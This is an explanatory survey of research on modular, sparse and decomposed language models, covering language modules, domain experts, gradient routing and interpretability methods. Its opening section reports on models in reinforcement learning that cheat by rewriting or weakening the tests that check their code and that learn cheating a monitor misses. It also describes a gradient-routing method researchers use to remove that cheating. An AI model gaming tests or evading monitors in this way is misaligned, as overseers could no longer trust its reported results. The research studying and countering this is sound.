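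Gradient routing can also target behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Some models learn to cheat, for example by rewriting the test that checks their code. A developer can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor only to decide which parameters learn. They add two small adapters, called "retain" and "forget", to a finished model. Attempts that the monitor flags as cheating change only the forget adapter, while all other attempts change both. The model also practises on separate tasks with only the retain adapter on. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

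The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model could solve honestly or cheat on in three ways. The monitor detected only one of these, which was replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but cheated in about 26 percent of attempts by removing a rule from the test. With gradient routing, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts before they deleted the forget adapter, and in almost none afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training when tested on a version where cheating was impossible. When they trained and deleted the same adapters without routing, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

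However, this does not demonstrate absorption. The model earned its reward with the trick the monitor could detect, so it never took up the others, and the retain adapter had little undetected cheating to learn from. In some smaller experiments, the model did cheat undetected throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced the cheating. Yet when Ward and colleagues measured the updates to the two adapters, they did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported for Spanish.

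They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming attempts, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating attempts. They then instructed the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The routed model never cheated, whereas a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30 percent of the tasks. Without that instruction, most methods rarely cheated and routing had no clear advantage. The researchers trained one model per method, so smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

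The method can fail if cheating becomes so common during training that the model stops attempting honest solutions, because training then has no honest attempts to strengthen. Deleting the forget adapter can also remove some of the useful skill along with the cheating, because honest attempts update both adapters.

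## Can a model be built from parts that work on their own?

Gradient routing reserves a small part of a model for one topic and leaves the rest shared. Some researchers have built much of the model from parts that each serve one language or subject. A developer could then run only the parts needed for a task, add a part for a new language, or remove a part if the owner of its training data withdraws permission. But a part trained only on French text doesn't benefit directly from Spanish text, so how much separation hurts performance depends on how much training on one language or subject improves performance on others.

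### A module for each language

When a model of fixed size learns more languages, it eventually gets worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens only because each language gets a smaller share of the training. They trained models to fill in missing words in 13, 30, 60 or 75 languages. Performance fell as they added languages, even when they trained the larger sets for longer to keep the same amount of text in each of the first 13 languages. The languages were therefore competing for the same parameters.

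Their alternative, X-MOD, adds a small module for each language to every layer. In each layer, French text passes through the attention and feed-forward parameters that all languages share, and then through the French module. The model has 270 million shared parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million. To teach the model a task, the researchers trained the shared parameters on English examples with the English modules in place. They then swapped in another language's modules and tested the model in that language.

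For comparison, they trained a model in which all languages shared a single module per layer. The table gives average scores for models trained on 60 languages.

| Test | X-MOD | One module for all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Reading comprehension (XQuAD) | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Reading comprehension (MLQA) | 66.7 | 64.2 |

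Some languages gained much more. In Swahili, the score for recognising names rose from 57.2 to 73.4.

Both models did the same amount of computation per word, but X-MOD had 690 million parameters, 420 million of them added by its 60 sets of modules, while the model with one module had 277 million. Some of X-MOD's improvement may therefore come from the extra parameters rather than from keeping languages apart. With only 13 languages, the model with one module was slightly better, although longer training almost closed the gap.

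Pfeiffer and colleagues could also add a language later by training a new module and new word vectors while keeping everything else frozen. On the sentence task, languages added this way did as well as those present from the start. But adding modules to a model already trained without them did not prevent the loss in performance that comes with covering more languages, and its scores still rose and fell with those of the fully shared model underneath.

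### What languages gain from sharing

X-MOD still shares most of its parameters, and recent measurements show what a complete separation would give up. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they compared a model trained only on the target language with a model trained on equal amounts of both:

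transfer score = (2d − d′) / d

Here d is the number of tokens the single-language model trained on (42 billion), and d′ is the total number of tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss on the target language. If the second language neither helps nor harms, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5.

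In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, so on average, languages interfered with each other more than they helped. There were many exceptions. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Indonesian and Malay, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, especially between unrelated languages. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the other scores from related training results.

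They also fitted a formula for what happens as the number of languages, K, grows:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens per language, and the other letters are constants. The positive exponent means that a model needs more parameters as languages are added, and the negative exponent means that it needs less text in each language because it also learns from the others. To handle four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less text per language.

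A developer could instead train four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages. This would take four times the original computation and parameters. The single larger model takes 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.84, times the original computation. By this estimate, sharing saves hardly any computation, but it saves nearly two-thirds of the parameters and about a third of the text. The saving in text matters most for languages that have little of it. But every request has to run through a model 1.4 times as large. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which is rare in real training data.

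The benefit of earlier training on other languages also fades as training continues. Longpre and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model further on one language and compared it with a model trained from scratch on that language alone. The model trained from scratch overtook the multilingual one after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A separate model can therefore be the better choice for a language with that much text, such as English or French, but rare languages have far less.

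### Experts for labelled subjects

Developers can also divide a model by subject. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The label on a text determines which expert it trains, so the model needs no trained router. All texts still use the same attention layers.

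The table compares the perplexity of the largest DEMix model with that of an ordinary model that did the same amount of computation.

| Source | Ordinary model | Only the source's own expert | Weighted mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Product reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Court opinions | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Web pages | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
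| News | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Reddit | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Average of all eight sources | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

The experts helped with specialised sources but did worse on web pages, news and Reddit. These sources cover many subjects and overlap with the others, so an expert trained on only one of them misses useful text. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that a fixed division into domains is "too rigid".

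They softened it by mixing the experts when the model is in use. Each expert's weight is proportional to

its prior weight × the probability it gave to the text so far

If a medical expert and a news expert start with equal weights, and the text so far is three times as probable under the medical expert, the medical expert's weight becomes 0.75 and the news expert's becomes 0.25. Weighting the experts this way helped with every source except court opinions, where it made no difference.

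The benefit shrank as the models grew. At the smallest size, the mixture had an average perplexity of 17.8, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of each source. At the largest size, the gap was only 13.4 to 13.6, although the DEMix model stored 7 billion parameters and the ordinary one 1.3 billion.

Adding eight experts to the largest model lowered its average perplexity on eight new sources from 17.0 to 12.5, without making it worse on the old sources. Removing an expert did not completely undo the effect of training on its source. In the smallest model, removal raised perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on the source, possibly because the shared attention layers had learned from every source.

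*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trained complete copies of a model on separate domains, merged them into one mixture of experts, and fine-tuned the result on data from all the domains together. That last step is impossible if a hospital or publisher cannot share its data.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that requirement. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers to make a new expert, then trains the copy on private data alongside the frozen original. Because all the new experts are trained to work with the same frozen original, they also work reasonably well with one another.

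A router normally has to learn from all the data at once. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains one vector that scores how well a token suits that owner's expert, and stacking these vectors produces the router. An owner can withdraw by removing their expert and its vector, and no other expert has learned from their data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but left its results on unrelated tests about the same.

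The first experiment with the method used public text and three simulated private collections: mathematics, code and educational text. The table gives average scores on 24 tests.

| Model | All tests | Code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 1.0 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 27.0 |

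The assembled model was much better than the public one, and on average better than any of its experts alone. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than the assembled one but used twice the computation, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to separation. The disadvantage of separation was clearest in code, where the assembled model did worse than both jointly trained models and its own code expert.

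### Letting documents form the groups

DEMix and FlexOlmo both need someone to define the domains. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object that domain labels are often ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole training set, and that fixed domains make the model difficult to use for a subject nobody planned for. Because the words in a document usually concern the same subject, they instead restrict all of a document's tokens to one limited pool of experts during training. Different documents can use different pools.

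For each token t, the router gives every expert i a probability pₜ(i). EMO averages these probabilities over the document's T tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool:

pool = the d experts with the largest (p₁(i) + … + p_T(i)) / T

It then sets the probability of every other expert to zero and rescales the rest:

new pₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / (sum of pₜ(j) over the experts j in the pool)

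Each token uses the experts with the highest new probabilities. Suppose a document has two tokens, and the router gives four experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first token and 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second. The averages are 0.35, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, so a pool of two keeps only experts 1 and 3. The second token can no longer use expert 4, which had its highest probability, and its probabilities for experts 1 and 3 are rescaled to 0.4 and 0.6. Over many documents, this restriction leads experts that are useful for the same subjects to work together.

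When every pool had 32 experts, the model worked best with about that many and got worse when it could use every expert. It scored 36.6 percent on the MMLU exam with 32 experts and 33.6 percent with the full set. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose (one more is always active). This raised the scores to 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with the full set.

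They also had to change the load balancing. Balancing within small batches spreads a document's tokens across the experts, while the pool restricts them to a few, and this conflict made training unstable. They therefore balanced over many more documents, as Qiu and colleagues had done, so that the model could use all its experts about equally while still using only a few for each document.

### Running a quarter of the experts

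The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. To prepare it for one subject, such as physics, the researchers ran example questions through it and kept the experts in each layer with the highest average router probabilities. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set. The table gives accuracy in percent without further training.

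| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

When EMO kept only a quarter of its experts, its scores on the two exams fell by about 1 point, and with an eighth they fell by 2 to 3. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10 points with a quarter of its experts and 15 with an eighth. Losses of that size would leave it at about 32 and 27 percent on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 percent. With only 8 experts per layer, EMO solved an arithmetic question that the ordinary model answered by printing "2005" over and over.

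The exam averages leave out the questions that MMLU and MMLU-Pro classify as "other". On those mixed questions, small sets of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is expected if each set covers a limited subject, but it also means that the losses are small only when a developer knows the subject in advance.

Tokens in the same document use similar experts partly because training requires it. Training doesn't require this of separate documents, so checking whether two documents about medicine use the same experts is a more informative test. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by how the router treated them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the ordinary model, and to topics such as health, film reviews and US politics in EMO. An AI system wrote these descriptions, but a comparison using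 24 human-defined domains supports them. The similarity in expert use between most pairs of domains was above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

These experiments show that a group of experts can work without the others, but not that removing the group would remove an ability from the model, because the remaining experts may be able to handle the same subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off experts for dangerous biology, but leave this to future work.

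Their claim that the full model matches an ordinary one is slightly generous:

| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO, 1 trillion tokens | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary, 130 billion tokens | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO, 130 billion tokens | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

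EMO did worse on four of the five measures after both lengths of training, by about 1 point on average. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so the 1.9-point gap there could be due to chance. But the generation tests have nearly 40,000 questions in total, and EMO scored 1.8 points lower on them both times, so it probably does perform slightly worse.

A developer may not need to apply the pool rule throughout training. The researchers also trained an ordinary model on 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule only during a final 50 billion, less than 5 percent of the training. When each model kept only a quarter of its experts, this one lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the ordinary model, so the short final stage gave most of the benefit at that size.

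They also fine-tuned a set of 32 experts on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts had alone.

### Learning what to share in a dense model

A model without separate experts can also learn which of its parameters to share. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, divided the weights of ordinary transformers into small groups, such as one attention head or a block of neurons. Each group can belong to a shared module, to a module for one domain, or partly to several. The assignment depends on how text from each domain would change the group:

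score for sharing = average cosine similarity between the domains' gradients

score for one domain = that domain's share of the total gradient size − its average cosine similarity with the other domains

Suppose code and law are the only two domains, and the code gradient for a group is three times as large as the law gradient. If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the group scores 0.1 for sharing, 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 for code and 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 for law, so it moves towards the code module. If the similarity is 0.9, sharing scores highest by far. Groups in the shared module learn from all the text, while groups in a domain's module learn mainly from that domain. The method is in effect gradient routing with masks that the model learns during training. Like DEMix, it needs a domain label for every training example.

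The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on six artificial tasks, such as copying and adding. They also continued training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on six kinds of real text. They then removed each domain's module and measured the rise in loss. For comparison, they trained other models the same way but assigned the groups to modules at random.

| Model | Module's own domain (nats) | Other domains (nats) | Own domain, random modules (nats) |
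|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

Removing a module mostly damaged performance in that module's domain, but the damage was too small to take the ability away. A rise of 0.166 nats increases perplexity by 18 percent, so a model without its legal module would still be good at predicting legal text. By comparison, switching off Chinese neurons in Mistral raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats.

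CORTEX had a lower loss than the best competing method in 10 of 12 comparisons on real text. Its loss was higher on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter model and on general text in the 32-billion-parameter model. The comparison is demanding because the best competitor varied from one domain to another.

When Meng and colleagues trained the small model with only the domain modules and no shared module, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 97.6 to 95.6 percent. The domain modules were also less specialised, as removing one did less selective damage in all six tasks. One explanation is that, without a shared module, each domain module has to learn some of the common skills itself.

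### Adding a language to a finished model

Research on language-specific neurons suggests where a trained model needs extra parameters for a new language. Li and Yanaka (2026) used this research in *NeuronMoE* to add Greek, Turkish and Hungarian to Llama 3.2 3B. They froze the original parameters and trained new experts on the new language, giving more experts to layers with more language-specific neurons. They identified these neurons using Kojima and colleagues' average-precision measure. For English and Greek, the first layer contained 342 such neurons and a layer near the middle contained 7.

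For Greek, this gave 49 experts, compared with 84 for an earlier method that allocates experts by how similarly a layer's attention represents the languages. With fewer experts, English scores were slightly higher on all four tests, but Greek scores were lower on all four. The average Greek score was 45.4 percent in the original model, 48.4 with 49 experts and 50.3 with 84. The smaller model achieved about three-fifths of the improvement with about three-fifths of the experts, but on one reading test it did slightly worse in Greek than the original model. The two models differ in both the number and location of their experts, so the comparison cannot show how much the neuron counts themselves helped.

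Another approach is to reuse the experts a model already has. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, further trained OLMoE, a mostly English model, on equal numbers of documents in seven languages. Use of the experts became more spread out in most layers, and the languages separated clearly only in the last few. The researchers had expected the languages to separate into different experts.

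There, languages that shared more tokens tended to use more similar experts (the correlation between shared vocabulary and difference in routing was −0.56). Whether languages were related mattered less. Hindi and Marathi share about 90 percent of their tokens and used similar experts, while English and Dutch, though both Germanic, share about 9 percent and did not use similar experts.

The researchers used these pairings to teach the model languages such as Marathi and Catalan. For Marathi, they looked at the last two layers and selected the experts that the router chose more often for Hindi than for any other language, typically five to seven per layer. They added the five experts in each of these layers that were most active across all languages. They trained only the selected experts, which make up less than 2 percent of the model, and the results were competitive with training the final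 layers in full. Training the Hindi experts without the shared ones consistently gave worse results.

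## Does separation make a model easier to understand?

A developer can know where an ability sits in a model without knowing how the model computes it. Suppose the developer deletes a biology module, and the model can no longer answer biology questions but keeps its other abilities. The developer then knows which parameters those answers depended on, but not how the parameters turned a question about enzymes into an answer, or which questions the model would have got wrong. An explanation of the computation should let the developer predict what the model does on untested inputs.

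GRAM's modules and EMO's topic-level experts show only where a model handles a topic. This narrows the search, since someone who wants to explain an answer about virology can start with the virology module. But the module contains many neurons and works with a large shared core, so the explanation would have to cover both.

To explain how language models work, some researchers train models whose inner workings are simple enough to understand. Others look for simpler parts inside an ordinary model.

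### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to almost every coordinate of the hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7 and half are kept, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights shrinks gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

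The idea behind making most weights zero is that spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training should give each concept a few neurons of its own. This differs from the separation in gradient routing because nobody assigns functions to the weights. Mixture-of-experts models are not sparse in this sense, because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

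The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and other small units that can do the task while everything else stays fixed at its average activation. They found it by learning a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights, and required a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect its units.

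Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

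Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake some long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04, which would be too low if the threshold were 0.1. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Knowing only which neurons the task depends on would not have suggested either test.

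A sparse model that yields these explanations needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as an ordinary model of similar ability. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but accepts it because zero weights guarantee that few parts interact. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers could not exceed tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability.

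Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day to analyze, even though they had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. The main units of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task.

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones, so they also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its hidden states and those of an ordinary four-layer model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. This steeply increased the ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Both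 experiments changed the ordinary model's activations, not its parameters.

### Small circuits can be misleading

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that the model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version, which requires "she" or "he", needed about 10 units.

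Circuits for a real task could also behave differently from the model. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The complete model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on this shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that failed on almost all of these same-gender sentences.

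Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The experiments also set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. Still, the results weaken the case for using circuit size as a measure of understanding. The prediction about long lists is better evidence, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the complete model.

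### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits by examining weights from the feed-forward layers individually. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

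recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001. The recovery is 0.9, the fraction of the increase that was reversed. Restoring the weight everywhere except where the rule applies should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, on average over ten new sets of text and by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens.

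In a pair of Drori's models trained on the same stories, 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. On a less strict test, changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

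Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the pair as having the same architecture, but according to Drori's post the ordinary model has a width of 128 and the sparse ones have widths of at least 1,024. Some of the difference may therefore come from width. Even in the sparse models, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights did not pass. The rules also explain only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Still, they can reveal finer distinctions than a neuron's activations. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues was active on numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights had separate rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

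### Splitting the parameters of a finished model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a model that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the latest version at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

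Each part is a rank-one matrix built from two vectors, u and v. For an incoming vector x, it adds u(v · x) to the output, which is u scaled by how strongly x points in the direction v. A part can spread over many neurons or several attention heads.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two parts:

- 1.5 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- 0.5 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

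For the input (1, 1), the first part produces the whole output, (3, 3). For (1, −1), the second part produces the whole output, (1, −1). The original matrix uses all four of its weights on both inputs, but only one part contributes to each output.

Real matrices can be split in countless ways, so the researchers train the parts to meet several conditions. The parts must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one token. A helper network estimates how important each part is for each token. Removing any combination of the parts estimated to be unimportant, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Training tests this with random combinations and with an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging combination.

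The adversary matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 points to a wrong word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a simple test. Removing only the second raises the wrong word's score by 5 points, which shows that this part was suppressing a mistake.

The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the 28 million parameters that are not word vectors into 38,912 parts. The decomposition used only 9,972 of these parts, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to words that join clauses.

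The parts reproduce the model only approximately. When the researchers scaled each part by its estimated importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9 percent of its training computation. An adversarial search run for more steps than the researchers normally allowed could also ruin the predictions completely.

Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows how unreliable a small circuit can be. The model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent after "lost". With only six parts on, the probability rises to 90 percent, apparently because they carry the information that a princess is female and detect that a pronoun may follow the verb. But when the adversary chose which of the remaining parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.05 percent. A more robust circuit needed 150 parts, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 44 percent.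 The researchers traced the strongest paths through this larger circuit but do not claim to understand all of it.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Each part responds to one direction and writes one direction, so a researcher can try to edit a model by changing what a part writes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, six parts in the third of the model's four layers responded mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers replaced the vector that one of these parts writes with a vector that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face. A simple substitution rule for colons would not work, because most colons do not begin an emoticon.

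For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix to make the same change. They measured unwanted changes to the model's predictions on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, and across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change than the hand edit near emoticons but more across the dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples caused less by both measures. So understanding the part did not produce a better edit than ordinary training with enough examples. Similarly, knowing where causal tracing locates a particular fact does not improve edits to that fact.

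Either method might do better or worse in another comparison. The hand edit was the first technique the researchers tried, and it needed no training examples. But they call the case cherry-picked, because the model had an unusually clear set of parts for emoticons. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since the researchers used the chosen part to find the training examples.

In online discussion of the method, a reader objected more generally that parameter decomposition favours parts that matter on few tokens, while the computations that most concern safety researchers, such as planning or deception, might be active on many. Success with an emoticon does not answer this objection, because emoticons are rare and easy to recognise.

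### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

One argument for sparse training and decomposition is that ordinary neurons are poor units for explaining a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports evidence against this from Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly when the other neurons were fixed at their averages. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

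Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations aᵢ instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

The researchers also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 important neurons, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These results show more than where the ability is located,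 because the groups correspond to steps in the reasoning and the interventions had the effects expected from those steps.

A multilingual example was harder to explain. The researchers asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons throughout the model, most numerous in the final layers, tracked the language of the question, but no single neuron determined the output language. Tens of neurons tracked the meaning of the word, such as "hot", or the quality it describes, such as temperature. No neuron represented "opposite" across all the questions. The list of neurons therefore separates language from meaning but doesn't show how the model gets from "hot" to "cold".

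Automatic descriptions of neurons can also mislead. One neuron contributed to sums ending in 7, but its description concerned years in texts about US presidents and history. The researchers also acknowledge that a circuit with hundreds of neurons is still too large for a person to follow easily.

In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that these neuron circuits might have the same flaw as the pruned ones, but had not checked. Fixing thousands of neurons at their averages could hide computations that cancel out. The risk is probably smaller here because the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated contribution instead of searching for the best-scoring set, but they did not test their circuits against an adversary.

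### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Model size | Strongest evidence of explanation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training | Up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Predicted errors on long lists, confirmed in the complete model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | A hand edit with roughly the intended effect | Extra training for each model, and an imperfect copy |
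| Tracing ordinary neurons | 8 billion parameters | Changes to single reasoning steps had the expected effects | No extra training, but hundreds of neurons per answer |

Sparse training has produced the most complete explanations, but only for very simple tasks in small models. Tracing neurons works on a far larger model but explains less of each computation. Its success weakens the argument that developers must build structure into a model before anyone can explain it. Built-in structure could still help, but nobody applied the same test to an ordinary and a sparse 8-billion-parameter model.

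None of these experiments tests modules for languages or subjects. A direct test would take a model with such modules and an ordinary model trained on the same data, then measure how accurately researchers can explain or edit each. No known study has done this. The closest comparisons are the 16-fold difference in circuit size and the pair of story models in which 9.6 and 1.5 percent of weights passed. Both concern only explanation, and both compare models by number of connections rather than by whether their functions are separate.
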